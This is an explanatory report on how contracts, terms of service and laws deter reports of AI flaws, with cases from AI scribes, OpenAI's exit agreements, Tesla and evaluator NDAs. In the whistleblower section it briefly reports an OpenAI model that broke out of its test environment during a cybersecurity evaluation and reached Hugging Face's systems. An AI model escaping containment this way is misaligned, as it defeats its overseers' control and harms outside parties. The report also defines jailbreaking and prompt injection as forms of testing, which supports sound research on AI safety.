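# Contracts and laws that suppress reports of AI flaws, and how other industries ended similar restrictions

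## What is an AI flaw report, and how can law or contract stop one?

An AI flaw report is an account of a fault in an AI system that someone gives to the developer, a regulator, a coordinating body or the public. Developers need these reports because they cannot foresee every setting in which people will use their products. But contracts and laws can make it risky to look for a fault or talk about one. Other industries have had the same problem. Sellers of health-record software used to put clauses in their contracts that kept hospitals from describing defects, and the US government later banned such clauses for software in its certification programme. Similar restrictions ended or weakened in computer security, product reviews, software benchmarks and drug trials. Several different things can stop an AI flaw report, and how much of the experience from other industries applies depends on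 which of them is involved.

### Flaws, incidents and flaw reports

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a design for a common reporting form, defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows a breach of a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. An incident is an event that has resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation. To separate the two, the form has a yes-or-no question on whether the flaw has already caused harm. "Flaw" is a wider term than "vulnerability", the security profession's word for a weakness that may lead to an incident, because a flaw needs no attacker.

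Medicine has examples of both flaws and incidents. Many doctors now use AI scribes, programs that draft notes from consultations. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes. In one consultation, the clinician asked about allergies and the patient answered, but the scribe's note recorded a prescription and omitted the allergy status. This was a flaw and not an incident, because no real patient took part. Fortune (2025) reported an incident in the British health service, in which an AI-generated summary introduced a false diagnosis into a healthy man's medical record. The man, who was in his twenties, received an appointment letter that made him fear he had diabetes.

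A flaw report must give enough detail for someone else to find the same fault. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel ask for the system, the time, a description of the fault, the steps to reproduce it and the policy it breaches. They also ask how often the bad output appears, because an AI system can answer the same request differently each time. Reporters cannot always supply all of this. Fox and colleagues could not obtain a version number for any of the three AI scribes, so they could only record the dates of their findings.

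Longpre, Zhu and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and found that their forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only 3 of the 12 accept anonymous reports, which matters to anyone whose contract forbids speaking.

### An example: the missing allergy

Suppose a company sells an AI system that drafts summaries of hospital records, and the system sometimes leaves out a patient's drug allergy. The next doctor reads the summary, sees no allergy and prescribes the drug.

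The company is invented, but the failure is realistic. Discharge summaries typically list allergies, according to *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, so a reader has some reason to assume that a patient has no allergies if the summary mentions none. Fox and colleagues verified 618 failures, and the largest group, with 111, concerned allergies and medication lists. That count includes duplicates, because several of their searches could catch the same mistake, and they put the number of separate mistakes at about 47. Some of the errors added an allergy instead of omitting one. One scribe recorded an aspirin allergy for a patient with chest pain whose answer to the question was inaudible.

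*OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 147 AI-drafted chart summaries in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and only 5 invented statements. An omission is hard to spot because, unlike an invented statement, it leaves nothing on the page to check against the record. A doctor reading one summary may never notice a missing allergy, so somebody has to compare many summaries with the records behind them.

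The flaw may be easy to fix once the developer knows about it. *RxEval* (2026) describes 137 cases in which an AI model, answering multiple-choice questions about prescriptions, picked a drug that the patient's allergy field ruled out. Repeating the allergy list at the end of the prompt corrected 117 of them. Choosing a drug is a different task from writing a summary, but the result suggests that a report of this kind can be very useful to a developer and take little work to act on.

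### Who might hold the report

Five kinds of people could come across the missing allergy, and each stands in a different legal relation to the developer.

An outside researcher tests the system without an invitation from its developer. They might give it invented patient records and count the allergies missing from its output. Such testing can be inexpensive. Fox and colleagues spent about $530 on model fees to search 565 notes and check what they found.

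A business customer such as a hospital sees how the system works with real patients. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) analysed doctors' comments on Abridge's AI scribe, covering 50,123 patient visits in a large US hospital system. Medication errors made up 18.5% of the safety-related comments. Outsiders could not have gathered these comments. The record was still incomplete, since 415 of the 470 physicians left no written comment, and Dai and colleagues point out that a doctor may correct an error without reporting it.

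An ordinary user usually sees only a single case of a flaw. In August 2026 the patient watchdog Healthwatch England warned that AI scribes were getting drug names and diagnoses wrong, and that patients were often the ones who noticed, according to The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*. A patient whose doctor uses the software has typically signed nothing with the developer, while one who pastes a hospital record into a chatbot has accepted the chatbot's terms.

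The employee may know more than any of these people, such as how often the allergy vanished in internal tests and whether a manager decided to ship the product anyway. A contracted evaluator is a person or firm that tests the system under an agreement with the developer. The evaluator may get early or deeper access, and the same agreement often determines what the evaluator can publish.

### Testing, access and speech

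A restraint can forbid the test, cut off the tester's access (usually by closing their account), or allow the test but forbid the tester to tell anyone the result. Each needs a different remedy. For example, a law that voids gag clauses (contract terms that forbid or penalise saying certain things about a product or company) does not reopen a closed account, and testers who are promised that their accounts will stay open may still be barred from publishing.

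Both kinds of silence occur among people who test AI systems. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) collected informal accounts from others in the field. Worry about suspension could delay or narrow a study. Uncertainty about publishing led some researchers to share findings only with close contacts, so the public heard late or not at all. These accounts come from researchers who did the work despite the risk, so they leave out anyone the risk deterred entirely.

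### How the legal instruments work

A nondisclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract in which a person or company promises not to share information that the contract defines as confidential. If the hospital's purchase contract defines the software's performance as confidential, the hospital has promised not to disclose the missing allergy. To enforce the promise, the other party can sue for damages or ask a court for an injunction, which here means an order to stay silent. An employer can also dismiss the person who spoke. Trade secret law protects valuable information that a company takes reasonable steps to keep secret. It can apply even to people who signed nothing, if they knew that someone broke a promise of secrecy by sharing the information.

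A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism, even when the criticism reveals no secret. In the United States, truth is a defence to defamation, but generally not to a claim that someone broke a promise not to criticise. A former employee who says "I would not trust those summaries with my own allergies" may have breached the clause without disclosing any confidential fact. The company enforces the clause as it would an NDA. Some contracts also make a payment conditional on silence, so a person who speaks loses the money.

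Terms of service are the contract that a user accepts, often with one click, to use a product. They normally include a usage policy, which lists forbidden uses. A user who breaks the usage policy breaks the contract, and the company can sue the user or close the account. The company can close an account immediately without going to a judge, and the user may get neither a reason nor an appeal.

Anti-hacking law applies to everyone, including people who have not agreed to any terms. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), covers accessing a computer without authorization and exceeding the authorization given. Prosecutors can bring charges, and the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, puts the penalties at up to a year in prison for simple trespass, rising to life when intentional damage to a computer results in death. Victims can also sue. Section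 1030(g), which *§ 7.06 Civil Liability Under the CFAA* reproduces, lets anyone who suffers damage or loss seek compensation and an injunction, subject to conditions. For AI testers, the difficulty is knowing what counts as authorization. A researcher who enters a forbidden prompt from a valid account has broken the provider's rules, but has not obviously accessed the computer without authorization or exceeded the authorization given.

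Anti-circumvention law protects the technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids circumventing a technological measure that effectively controls access to a protected work (U.S. Copyright Office, *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*). Anyone injured by a violation can sue, and a court can order the violator to stop (Counsel Stack, *Civil remedies*). The injured party can choose between its actual losses (plus the violator's profits) and statutory damages, which the copy at Justia gives as $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. If a court ever treated each of a thousand prompts in an automated test as a separate act, statutory damages would total between $200,000 and $2.5 million. Criminal liability applies only to wilful violations for commercial advantage or private financial gain, with a maximum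 penalty of $500,000 and five years in prison for a first offence (Counsel Stack, *Criminal offenses and penalties*).

The table applies these instruments to the missing allergy.

| Who holds the report | How they learn of the missing allergy | Likely restraint | What it blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside researcher | Runs invented records through the system | Terms of service; anti-hacking and anti-circumvention law | Testing and access, sometimes publication |
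| Business customer | Compares summaries with patients' records | NDA or non-disparagement clause in the purchase contract | Speech |
| Ordinary user | Notices an error in one summary | Terms of service, if the user accepted any | Mostly access |
| Employee | Sees internal test results | NDA, non-disparagement clause, trade secret law | Speech |
| Contracted evaluator | Tests the system for the developer | NDA, often with a right for the developer to review publications | Speech, and access to future work |

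### Why a weak term can still deter

A contract term can keep findings from being published even if a court might refuse to enforce it or the company might never try. *IBIB* (2026), a comparison of commercial AI services by employees of the software vendor Iterate.ai, names eleven systems but withholds one provider's identity and results because its public terms prohibit benchmarking. The researchers will not name that provider without written permission. *Silent Updates* (2026) found terms that could restrict benchmarking at six of nine AI providers. Fox and colleagues made a smaller concession. Their published study paraphrases most of the faulty text because the scribes' terms do not permit reproducing their notes at length.

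This caution is reasonable because the reporter carries the risk while most of the benefit goes to strangers, in this case future patients. Defending a lawsuit costs money even for the side that wins. A researcher can also lose an account without any court reviewing the term, and may then lose the means to do other work. Vague terms add to the risk. Longpre and Appel note that terms against "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection" can deter flaw-finding if someone reads them broadly, and a researcher without a lawyer has to guess how the company reads them. One researcher's caution also makes others cautious, because many wait to see what happens to whoever reports first.

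### Legitimate secrecy, coordinated disclosure and safe harbor

There are good reasons for some confidentiality. A developer may have spent years on a training method that a rival could copy from one document. Patients have a claim to keep their records private, and a careless report on the missing allergy could expose a real person's chart. Details of some flaws would also help people who want to misuse the system, especially before the flaws are fixed. None of these reasons justifies hiding the fact that a product leaves out allergies, though they might justify withholding the evidence for it.

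Coordinated disclosure is the usual compromise in computer security. The finder tells the maker first, and publishes once the maker has fixed the fault or an agreed time has passed. That time is usually 90 days, according to Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues. Their model rules also tell researchers who accidentally find other people's data to stop, report it at once and delete all copies. Coordinated disclosure is harder with AI because several developers' systems often share a flaw, and a finder who tells one company leaves the others uninformed.

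A safe harbor reduces the risks to the person who finds a flaw. In a legal safe harbor, the developer promises not to sue over good-faith research, meaning tests that aim to find and fix flaws and are designed to avoid harm. The version that Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues drafted treats such research as authorized under the CFAA, gives up claims under section 1201 and waives conflicting terms of service. In a technical safe harbor, the developer promises not to suspend the researcher's account and offers an appeal if it does. Both protect the researcher less if the company alone decides who acted in good faith. A developer can also give up only its own claims, so its promise does not bind prosecutors or other companies whose systems have the same flaw.

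## What do AI companies' terms and contracts forbid outsiders to do or say?

The public terms of the large AI developers mostly restrict how people may test a product. They rarely forbid anyone to describe a fault that came up in ordinary use. Requirements to stay silent are more common in contracts that fewer people sign, such as those for business purchases, evaluators and early-access programmes.

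### What the public terms forbid

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) took effect on 1 January 2026 and cover ChatGPT and the company's other services for individuals. They ban reverse engineering, which includes trying to discover the "underlying components" of the services. They also forbid users to extract data or output automatically or to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations", but no clause forbids publishing findings.

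Businesses and developers have a separate contract. They usually reach the models through an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send requests directly. A 2025 copy of OpenAI's *Services Agreement* repeats the bans on reverse engineering and bypassing safeguards, but its ban on data extraction makes an exception for extraction "permitted through the Services". A script that sends a thousand invented patient records through the API is therefore probably acceptable, but running the same script on the ChatGPT website would breach the consumer terms.

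Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) bar access "through automated or non-human means" unless the user has an API key or other permission. They also ban scraping, reverse engineering and bypassing protective measures. The terms date from 8 October 2025, and ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Consumer Terms*, a page from a commercial tracking service, still listed that date on 21 October 2026. For API customers, Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* forbid reverse engineering or duplicating the services, building a competing product, and helping anyone else to try.

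Midjourney's *Terms of Service* (2026), in effect since 27 May, ban all automated tools and allow each user only one account. A researcher who wants to test the image generator on a large scale has to enter every prompt by hand.

SpaceXSI (formerly xAI), which makes the chatbot Grok, has the most direct ban on adversarial testing. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), effective 14 August, prohibits "Jailbreaking, adversarial prompting, or prompt injection". Jailbreaking means wording a request so that a model ignores its safety rules, and prompt injection means planting instructions in material that the model reads. The policy exempts members of an official red team (a group authorised to attack the system to find its weaknesses) and people with "official written consent". The January 2025 version required the company's "official blessing". The new wording is clearer, but researchers can no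 longer rely on an informal go-ahead.

Google's general terms that took effect in May 2024 also forbade jailbreaking, adversarial prompting and prompt injection, except in Google's own safety and bug-testing programmes. Meta's usage policy for Llama 3.2, from September 2024, forbade users to deliberately circumvent or remove safety measures. Meta has released many of its Llama models as downloads, and it cannot lock someone out of a model that runs on their own computer. To enforce the policy, it would have to end the licence or sue.

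Usage policies also list content that users must not produce, such as hate speech or instructions for weapons. These lists seldom distinguish people who want the content from people testing whether the system will produce it. Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that the terms of popular systems therefore prohibited much of the published research on AI vulnerabilities.

The terms obstruct tests for some flaws more than others. The flaw in the earlier example, a summary that omits an allergy, appears in ordinary use, so a researcher only needs to submit enough records and read the summaries. The rules on automation are the main obstacle, and an API account removes most of it. It is harder to test whether the same system would reveal another patient's record, or whether a user could persuade a chatbot to recommend a lethal dose. The researcher would have to try to defeat a safeguard, which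 OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXSI all forbid.

AI companies need rules against misuse. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) reports that, from 25 December 2025 onwards, Grok users generated at least 20,000 images that breached the terms and that the European Commission declared illegal. xAI had said it would suspend such users, but the study found that it had done little to stop them. A ban of this kind may deter a careful researcher more than someone who means to cause harm, because the researcher publishes under a real name.

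### Clauses that could restrict speech

One clause in Anthropic's consumer terms comes close to restricting speech. It forbids any use that Anthropic reasonably believes exposes it or others to detriment "of any type, including reputational harms". The clause covers use of the service, not publication, so someone who writes about an error they came across has not obviously broken it. But a researcher who tests the product to publish its failures might worry that the testing is a forbidden use.

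SpaceXSI's consumer *Terms of Service* (2026) require permission for "using Output" or the company's name, and refer to its brand guidelines for details. The clause seems to be about branding, but read literally, it could cover a researcher who publishes a faulty answer from Grok.

The strongest restriction on speech in these documents is in SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) for enterprise customers, last updated on 27 October. The terms treat "performance information relating to the Services" as SpaceXSI's confidential information, even if nobody has marked it confidential. Customers may share it with staff and advisers who need it and are bound to secrecy, but they need SpaceXSI's written approval to share it with anyone else.

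Suppose the hospital in the earlier example had bought its summarising system on these terms. It would own the output, so it could probably publish one summary with a missing allergy after removing the patient's details. A report that the system omitted the allergy in 40 of 1,000 summaries would be far more useful to other hospitals, but it would also look much more like performance information.

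Reporting the fault to SpaceXSI first might not help. The customer assigns its rights in any feedback to SpaceXSI, and the contract counts feedback as part of the company's technology, all of which is confidential. On a literal reading, the hospital's own flaw report becomes SpaceXSI's confidential information, which would defeat coordinated disclosure. Against this reading, the hospital could argue that the general definition of confidential information covers what one party discloses to the other, and that the contract exempts information the recipient developed independently. It would need a lawyer to judge how strong those arguments are.

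The contract generally limits each side's liability to 12 months of fees, but a customer that breaches confidentiality could owe more because the limit does not apply to such breaches. SpaceXSI can also seek an injunction. The duty of secrecy normally lasts for five years after the contract ends. The customer may disclose what a law or court order requires, after giving SpaceXSI notice where the law allows and a chance to object, but the confidentiality section has no exception for a voluntary report to a regulator.

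The privacy rules in the same contract make the hospital's silence more harmful. A customer that sends patient records must use a version of the service that deletes each prompt and output after delivering the answer and keeps no logs, even for safety or debugging. This protects patients, but it also prevents SpaceXSI from looking for missing allergies in its own records, which leaves the evidence with the hospital, the party bound to secrecy.

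The findings on benchmarking terms in *Silent Updates* suggest that other providers' contracts may also limit what customers publish. Some confidentiality clauses are narrower. A clause in an archived version of Google Cloud's service terms (2025) makes its "Premium Software" confidential but does not mention how well the software performs.

| Terms | Automated testing | Getting past safeguards | Clauses that could affect publication |
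|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, individuals | Bans automatic extraction of data or output | Banned | Rules on use of its name and logo |
| Anthropic, individuals | Bans scraping, and bots without an API key or permission | Banned | Ban on use that risks "reputational harms" |
| Midjourney, all users | Bans automated tools | No general clause | None about findings |
| SpaceXSI, individuals | Bans scraping and unauthorised bots | Banned without written consent | Permission for "using Output" |
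| SpaceXSI, businesses | Same usage policy | Same usage policy | Performance information is confidential |

### Government purchases

Government buyers can sometimes get better terms. A 2025 agreement that xAI adapted for US federal customers allowed only non-material changes to the usage policy. It also required any separate terms for test versions to go to a government contracting officer for review, which gave the officer a chance to notice a secrecy clause before it took effect.

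A 2025 public-sector agreement from Google acknowledges that the customer may have to comply with the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the US law that lets people request government records. A flaw report may still not be released, because FOIA exempts confidential commercial information and someone must know enough to request the record. The agreement also lets the customer say publicly that it uses Google, whereas SpaceXSI's business terms require written approval before either side uses the other's name.

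### The 2024 survey of seven developers

In early 2024, Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. They checked whether each company published a usage policy, gave access to more than final outputs, ran a programme for researchers, paid for reports of security faults and offered a safe harbor. They also checked whether each company explained how it caught and punished violations, gave users a reason for its actions and allowed appeals.

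All seven companies published a usage policy, but only OpenAI and Anthropic gave significant detail about enforcement. None told users the specific reason a prompt had broken the rules, though Google and Inflection gave some general justification. OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney had an appeals process.

*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, reported a similar pattern among ten developers in 2023. All ten disclosed which uses they prohibited, but only three disclosed how they enforced the rules and only two gave users any justification. Both studies recorded only what companies disclosed, so neither could show how often companies punished researchers or whether appeals succeeded.

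Some companies were also vague about whether they welcomed outside tests. Longpre and colleagues quote an OpenAI publication policy that called it important for the "broader world" to evaluate its products. They emailed OpenAI to ask how this fit with its usage policy and got no reply, but OpenAI widened its safe harbor after reading a draft of their paper.

Appeal processes have since become more common. Anthropic now directs users to instructions for appealing a suspension, which the 2024 survey did not find. SpaceXSI, which was not in the survey, accepts appeals by email but can suspend consumers without notice at its sole discretion. It normally gives business customers at least two business days to correct a breach before suspending them.

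In its 2023 terms, Midjourney warned people who knowingly infringed intellectual property and cost the company money that "we're going to come find You". The May 2026 terms no longer include this threat, but Midjourney can still ban users "at any time, and for any reason", and the terms mention no appeal. Midjourney also threatens legal action or a permanent ban for using the service to "try to violate" intellectual property rights. That could include an artist who requests a famous film character to see whether the system will copy it.

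### How companies have enforced their terms

A suspension can end a research project because most leading commercial models require an account. Social media researchers can often study public posts without the platform's help, but a chatbot's answers are visible only to the person who asked.

The best-known suspensions are those of Reid Southen, a film concept artist who worked with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus to test whether Midjourney reproduced copyrighted images. Longpre and colleagues, who include Southen, write that Midjourney repeatedly suspended him without warning or justification. They write that such suspensions quickly cost hundreds of dollars because Midjourney gives no refunds. Midjourney also blocks credit cards and email addresses, which makes it hard to open a new account.

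The same paper reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and, most often, Midjourney suspended people doing public-interest research. It withholds most details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders cannot check whether a company had some other reason to act. The paper also describes OpenAI's enforcement as often lax, so breaking a rule did not always lead to a suspension.

A public example came in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem in hidden text before it answers. WIRED reported that OpenAI was warning users who tried to uncover this reasoning and threatening to revoke their access. Marco Figueroa, who managed AI bug bounty programmes at Mozilla, complained publicly that a warning was hindering his safety research. OpenAI had said it hid the reasoning partly for competitive advantage and partly to keep the option of monitoring it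 for safety.

OpenAI also objected to tests that a newspaper used as evidence in court. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023 and attached examples of ChatGPT reproducing its articles. In a February 2024 filing, OpenAI alleged that the Times had "paid someone to hack" its products, using tens of thousands of attempts and prompts that broke OpenAI's terms. A lawyer for the Times replied that the newspaper had simply used the product to look for evidence of copying. OpenAI did not sue the Times for hacking, and it sought dismissal on other grounds, such as the time limit for older claims, although Longpre and colleagues describe the filing as an attempt to dismiss the case because of the alleged hacking. A researcher who read the filing would still learn that a company might call persistent prompting "hacking" when the results hurt it.

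In August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's API access to its Claude models, WIRED reported. OpenAI had been using them in internal tests that compared the two companies' models on coding, writing and safety. Anthropic said that OpenAI's technical staff had also used Anthropic's coding tool, in breach of its terms. OpenAI replied that evaluating other companies' systems was standard in the industry. Anthropic said it would continue to allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. A company can have a good commercial reason to stop a rival from copying its product, but OpenAI also used this access for safety tests, and Anthropic decided which uses could continue.

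A user who breaks the terms might also have to pay the company's costs. Under Anthropic's consumer terms, the user agrees to cover losses and reasonable legal fees that arise from a breach or an alleged breach. SpaceXSI has a similar clause. OpenAI's terms for individuals apply such a clause only to businesses and organisations, and only for claims by third parties. Companies may never invoke these clauses against a researcher, but a university's lawyers would have to consider them.

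### Contracts with evaluators

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. METR disclosed that it had worked under an NDA and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. It said this was because OpenAI had shared sensitive information, and that none of its other published reports had needed such approval. OpenAI had given METR access to the model's reasoning, which ordinary users could not see.

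METR disclosed the review arrangement, so readers of the GPT-5 report could take it into account, but they could not know whether the review had changed anything. A company can use the same right of approval to remove a trade secret or an embarrassing result, and the published text may look the same either way.

A contract prevented the research organisation Epoch AI from disclosing that OpenAI had funded the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions. Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of difficult, unpublished mathematics problems for testing AI models, in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on the benchmark, far above earlier models. Epoch AI added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to its paper at about the same time.

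Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. After a contractor complained online in January 2025, Tamay Besiroglu, then associate director of Epoch AI, said the organisation had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. Besiroglu also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems, and that Epoch AI was holding back some problems to check the results.

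People needed to know who the funder was to judge o3's score, and knowing might have affected whether the mathematicians took part. The secrecy did not hide a flaw in o3, and it does not show that OpenAI cheated. There was a good reason to keep the problems themselves secret, since a published problem can end up in a model's training data, but that did not require hiding the funder.

### Tesla's agreements with drivers

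Tesla asked ordinary customers to limit what they said about software they were testing on public roads. In October 2020 it began giving selected owners a test version of Full Self-Driving, which steers, brakes and accelerates in city traffic while the driver supervises. Testers had to accept a non-disclosure agreement. In September 2021, Vice's technology site Motherboard reported that, in the agreement, Tesla told testers to be selective about what they shared on social media and not to speak to journalists or give them test rides. Tesla also warned them that many people wanted the company to fail.

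Testers still posted many videos, some showing the software making dangerous mistakes, but the agreement may have made what the public saw more favourable overall. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that month that the agreement was probably unnecessary and that many testers ignored it.

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), relies partly on drivers' complaints to find defects. In a letter to Tesla on 12 October 2021, it called any agreement that might prevent or dissuade testers from reporting safety concerns to it "unacceptable". It added that limits on public sharing also harmed its work, because it learns about defects from public sources. Tesla dropped the NDA at about that time.

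NHTSA's second point matters for AI contracts because a company could fix the most obvious problem by adding an exception for reports to regulators, and still forbid customers to speak in public. But a regulator may not know which product to investigate until people start to describe the same fault publicly. Tesla's case shows that a regulator can object to an NDA before a tester breaks it and is sued, though it doesn't show how much the letter achieved by itself, since Musk had already questioned the agreement.

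### How much do the terms deter?

Researchers have said that the terms affect their work, but nobody knows how many flaw reports the terms have prevented. Informal accounts collected by Longpre and colleagues suggest that some researchers choose safer subjects. A researcher might test text instead of disturbing images, or study a mild attack instead of a dangerous one. Such a study still gets published, so counting papers would not show what the researcher avoided.

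Deterrence may also affect which systems people test. The same authors found that most of the research they knew of concerned OpenAI's models or Meta's Llama. They explain that Llama appealed to researchers partly because they could run it on their own computers without risking an account suspension. But downloadable models are also easier to study in depth, so the preference for Llama does not measure fear of suspension.

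Permission from the company does not fully solve the problem. According to these accounts, researchers had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI made it easier to join its access programme, and some applicants to company programmes never got an answer. If this impression is right, the people with the safest access are those the company already knows, who may also have the most to lose by publishing something it dislikes.

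In March 2024, Longpre and several co-authors also published an open letter asking AI companies to protect independent evaluation. More than 300 people signed it, including many AI researchers. The letter is good evidence that the concern was widespread in the field, but it does not show how many signers had abandoned a test, and people who supported the cause were more likely to sign.

There is also evidence that the terms often fail to deter researchers. They have published many jailbreaks of commercial systems whose terms forbid them, and Longpre and colleagues cite dozens of papers on the weaknesses of released models. The terms probably deter academics backed by a university less than they deter a nurse or a small software firm. They may also do less to deter reports of jailbreaks, which bring a researcher attention, than reports of dull faults such as an allergy missing from a summary.

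A better estimate would need a survey that includes people who considered a test and decided against it, and asks whether contract terms stopped them or something else did, such as cost, lack of time or fear of helping criminals. Without such a survey, the clearest evidence comes from researchers who finish the work and then publish less than they found. For example, the comparison by Iterate.ai's employees leaves one provider unnamed. If a hospital never counts its missing allergies, there is no report in which anyone could notice an omission.

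## What can AI employees disclose despite their secrecy agreements?

Employees of AI companies usually sign stricter agreements than customers do. They sign an NDA when they join and often another contract when they leave. In the United States, these agreements generally cannot stop employees from reporting suspected lawbreaking to the authorities. US law gives much less protection to employees who warn of a danger that breaks no law, and very little to those who tell the public. European Union law protects some public disclosures, but it too focuses on breaches of law.

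### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. The agreement also forbade them to reveal that it existed, as Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that month. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether a silent former employee had no concerns or had promised not to voice them.

Employees signed because they could otherwise lose their equity. AI companies give staff much of their pay as shares or similar interests, which vest (become the employee's own) over several years. OpenAI's documents allowed it to cancel vested equity if a departing employee refused to sign or later broke the agreement. Vox also published documents showing that the company could exclude former staff from tender offers, the occasional chances for employees of a private company to sell their equity.

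Non-disparagement clauses are common in severance deals, but the employer normally offers extra money in return. At OpenAI, people who refused to sign instead risked losing pay they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign and risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity.

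OpenAI backed down after the press coverage. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents that contained the cancellation terms and bore Altman's signature. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed the exit papers. It also removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from existing clauses, unless the company had also promised not to disparage them.

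Former employees still had to protect confidential information. They could now say that they distrusted OpenAI's safety work, but might breach a contract by publishing the test results that caused their distrust.

In July 2024, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the company, like OpenAI, had put non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements, and that those agreements had not made clear whether people could mention the clauses. McCandlish said that anyone who had signed could say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the clauses against people who raised safety concerns.

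### The "right to warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI, six of them anonymous, and two were from Google DeepMind. They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies that might be failing to address those concerns.

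The letter asked AI companies to stop forbidding criticism about risks or using vested equity to punish it. It also asked them to provide an anonymous way to reach the company's board, regulators and an independent expert body, and to allow open criticism while protecting trade secrets. The most contested request was that companies not retaliate against staff who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

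OpenAI replied that it agreed on the need for rigorous debate and already had an anonymous hotline. The letter's thirteen signers are a small number compared with the staff of two large companies, so the letter cannot show how many employees felt silenced. But fear of breaching a contract would also have kept people from signing the letter.

### Dangers that break no law

The signers also argued that ordinary whistleblower law did not help them, because it protects reports of illegal conduct, and many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. For example, in California, where many AI companies are based, Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe that they are disclosing a violation of law, according to a summary by the state's Senate Judiciary Committee. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act protects warnings about a "substantial and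 specific danger" to the public, but only when government employees make them.

In a recent example from Sayidali and colleagues, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation. It used a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether US law would have protected an employee who had foreseen the breach and warned a government body.

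The same problem arises with the hospital software that omitted an allergy in the earlier example. Suppose internal tests show that the software often makes this error. If the company tells hospitals that it has found no such errors, an employee can report suspected fraud. But if the company sells the software without making any false claims, there may be no violation to report.

Since 2016, federal trade secret law has also given people immunity when they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if their sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

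### The complaint about OpenAI and SEC Rule 21F-17

In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained about OpenAI's agreements to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. They alleged that the agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up the cash awards the SEC pays for useful reports. They also alleged that the non-disparagement clause had no exception for reporting securities violations. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make such disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit process. Senator Chuck Grassley also wrote to Altman about the agreements that year, according to his office.

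The complaint relied on SEC Rule 21F-17, a 2011 rule that forbids impeding anyone from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation. Enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement to stop such communication breaks the rule.

The SEC can penalize a company for impeding whistleblowers without proving that anyone stayed silent. In its first case under the rule against this, in 2015, the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 because it had warned witnesses in internal investigations that they could lose their jobs for discussing the matter without its lawyers' approval. The SEC knew of no one the warning had silenced. The rule also applies to private companies, and many AI developers have been private. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 over exit agreements that made employees give up whistleblower awards.

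Sayidali and colleagues report that the SEC brought a record number of these cases in the 2024 financial year, one of which ended in an $18 million penalty. They argue that companies still write unenforceable NDAs because the NDAs deter reports, citing a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The GAO found that sweeping NDAs deter reports even when no court would enforce them, because employees do not know they are unenforceable.

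Rule 21F-17 covers only communications with the SEC, and only about possible securities violations. An employee who knew about the missing allergies could rely on the rule if the company had misled investors about the software's accuracy. The rule would not protect a warning to a health regulator, a journalist or the hospitals that use the product.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, protects some warnings about lawful conduct, but only under narrow conditions. It applies to frontier developers, who train general-purpose models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

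This protection applies only to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as an injury caused by a loss of control over a model. In *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the Institute for Law & AI points out that a court could read this definition to include anyone who works on information security, or only a few members of a safety team. The definition excludes contractors, although AI companies often use them to test models.

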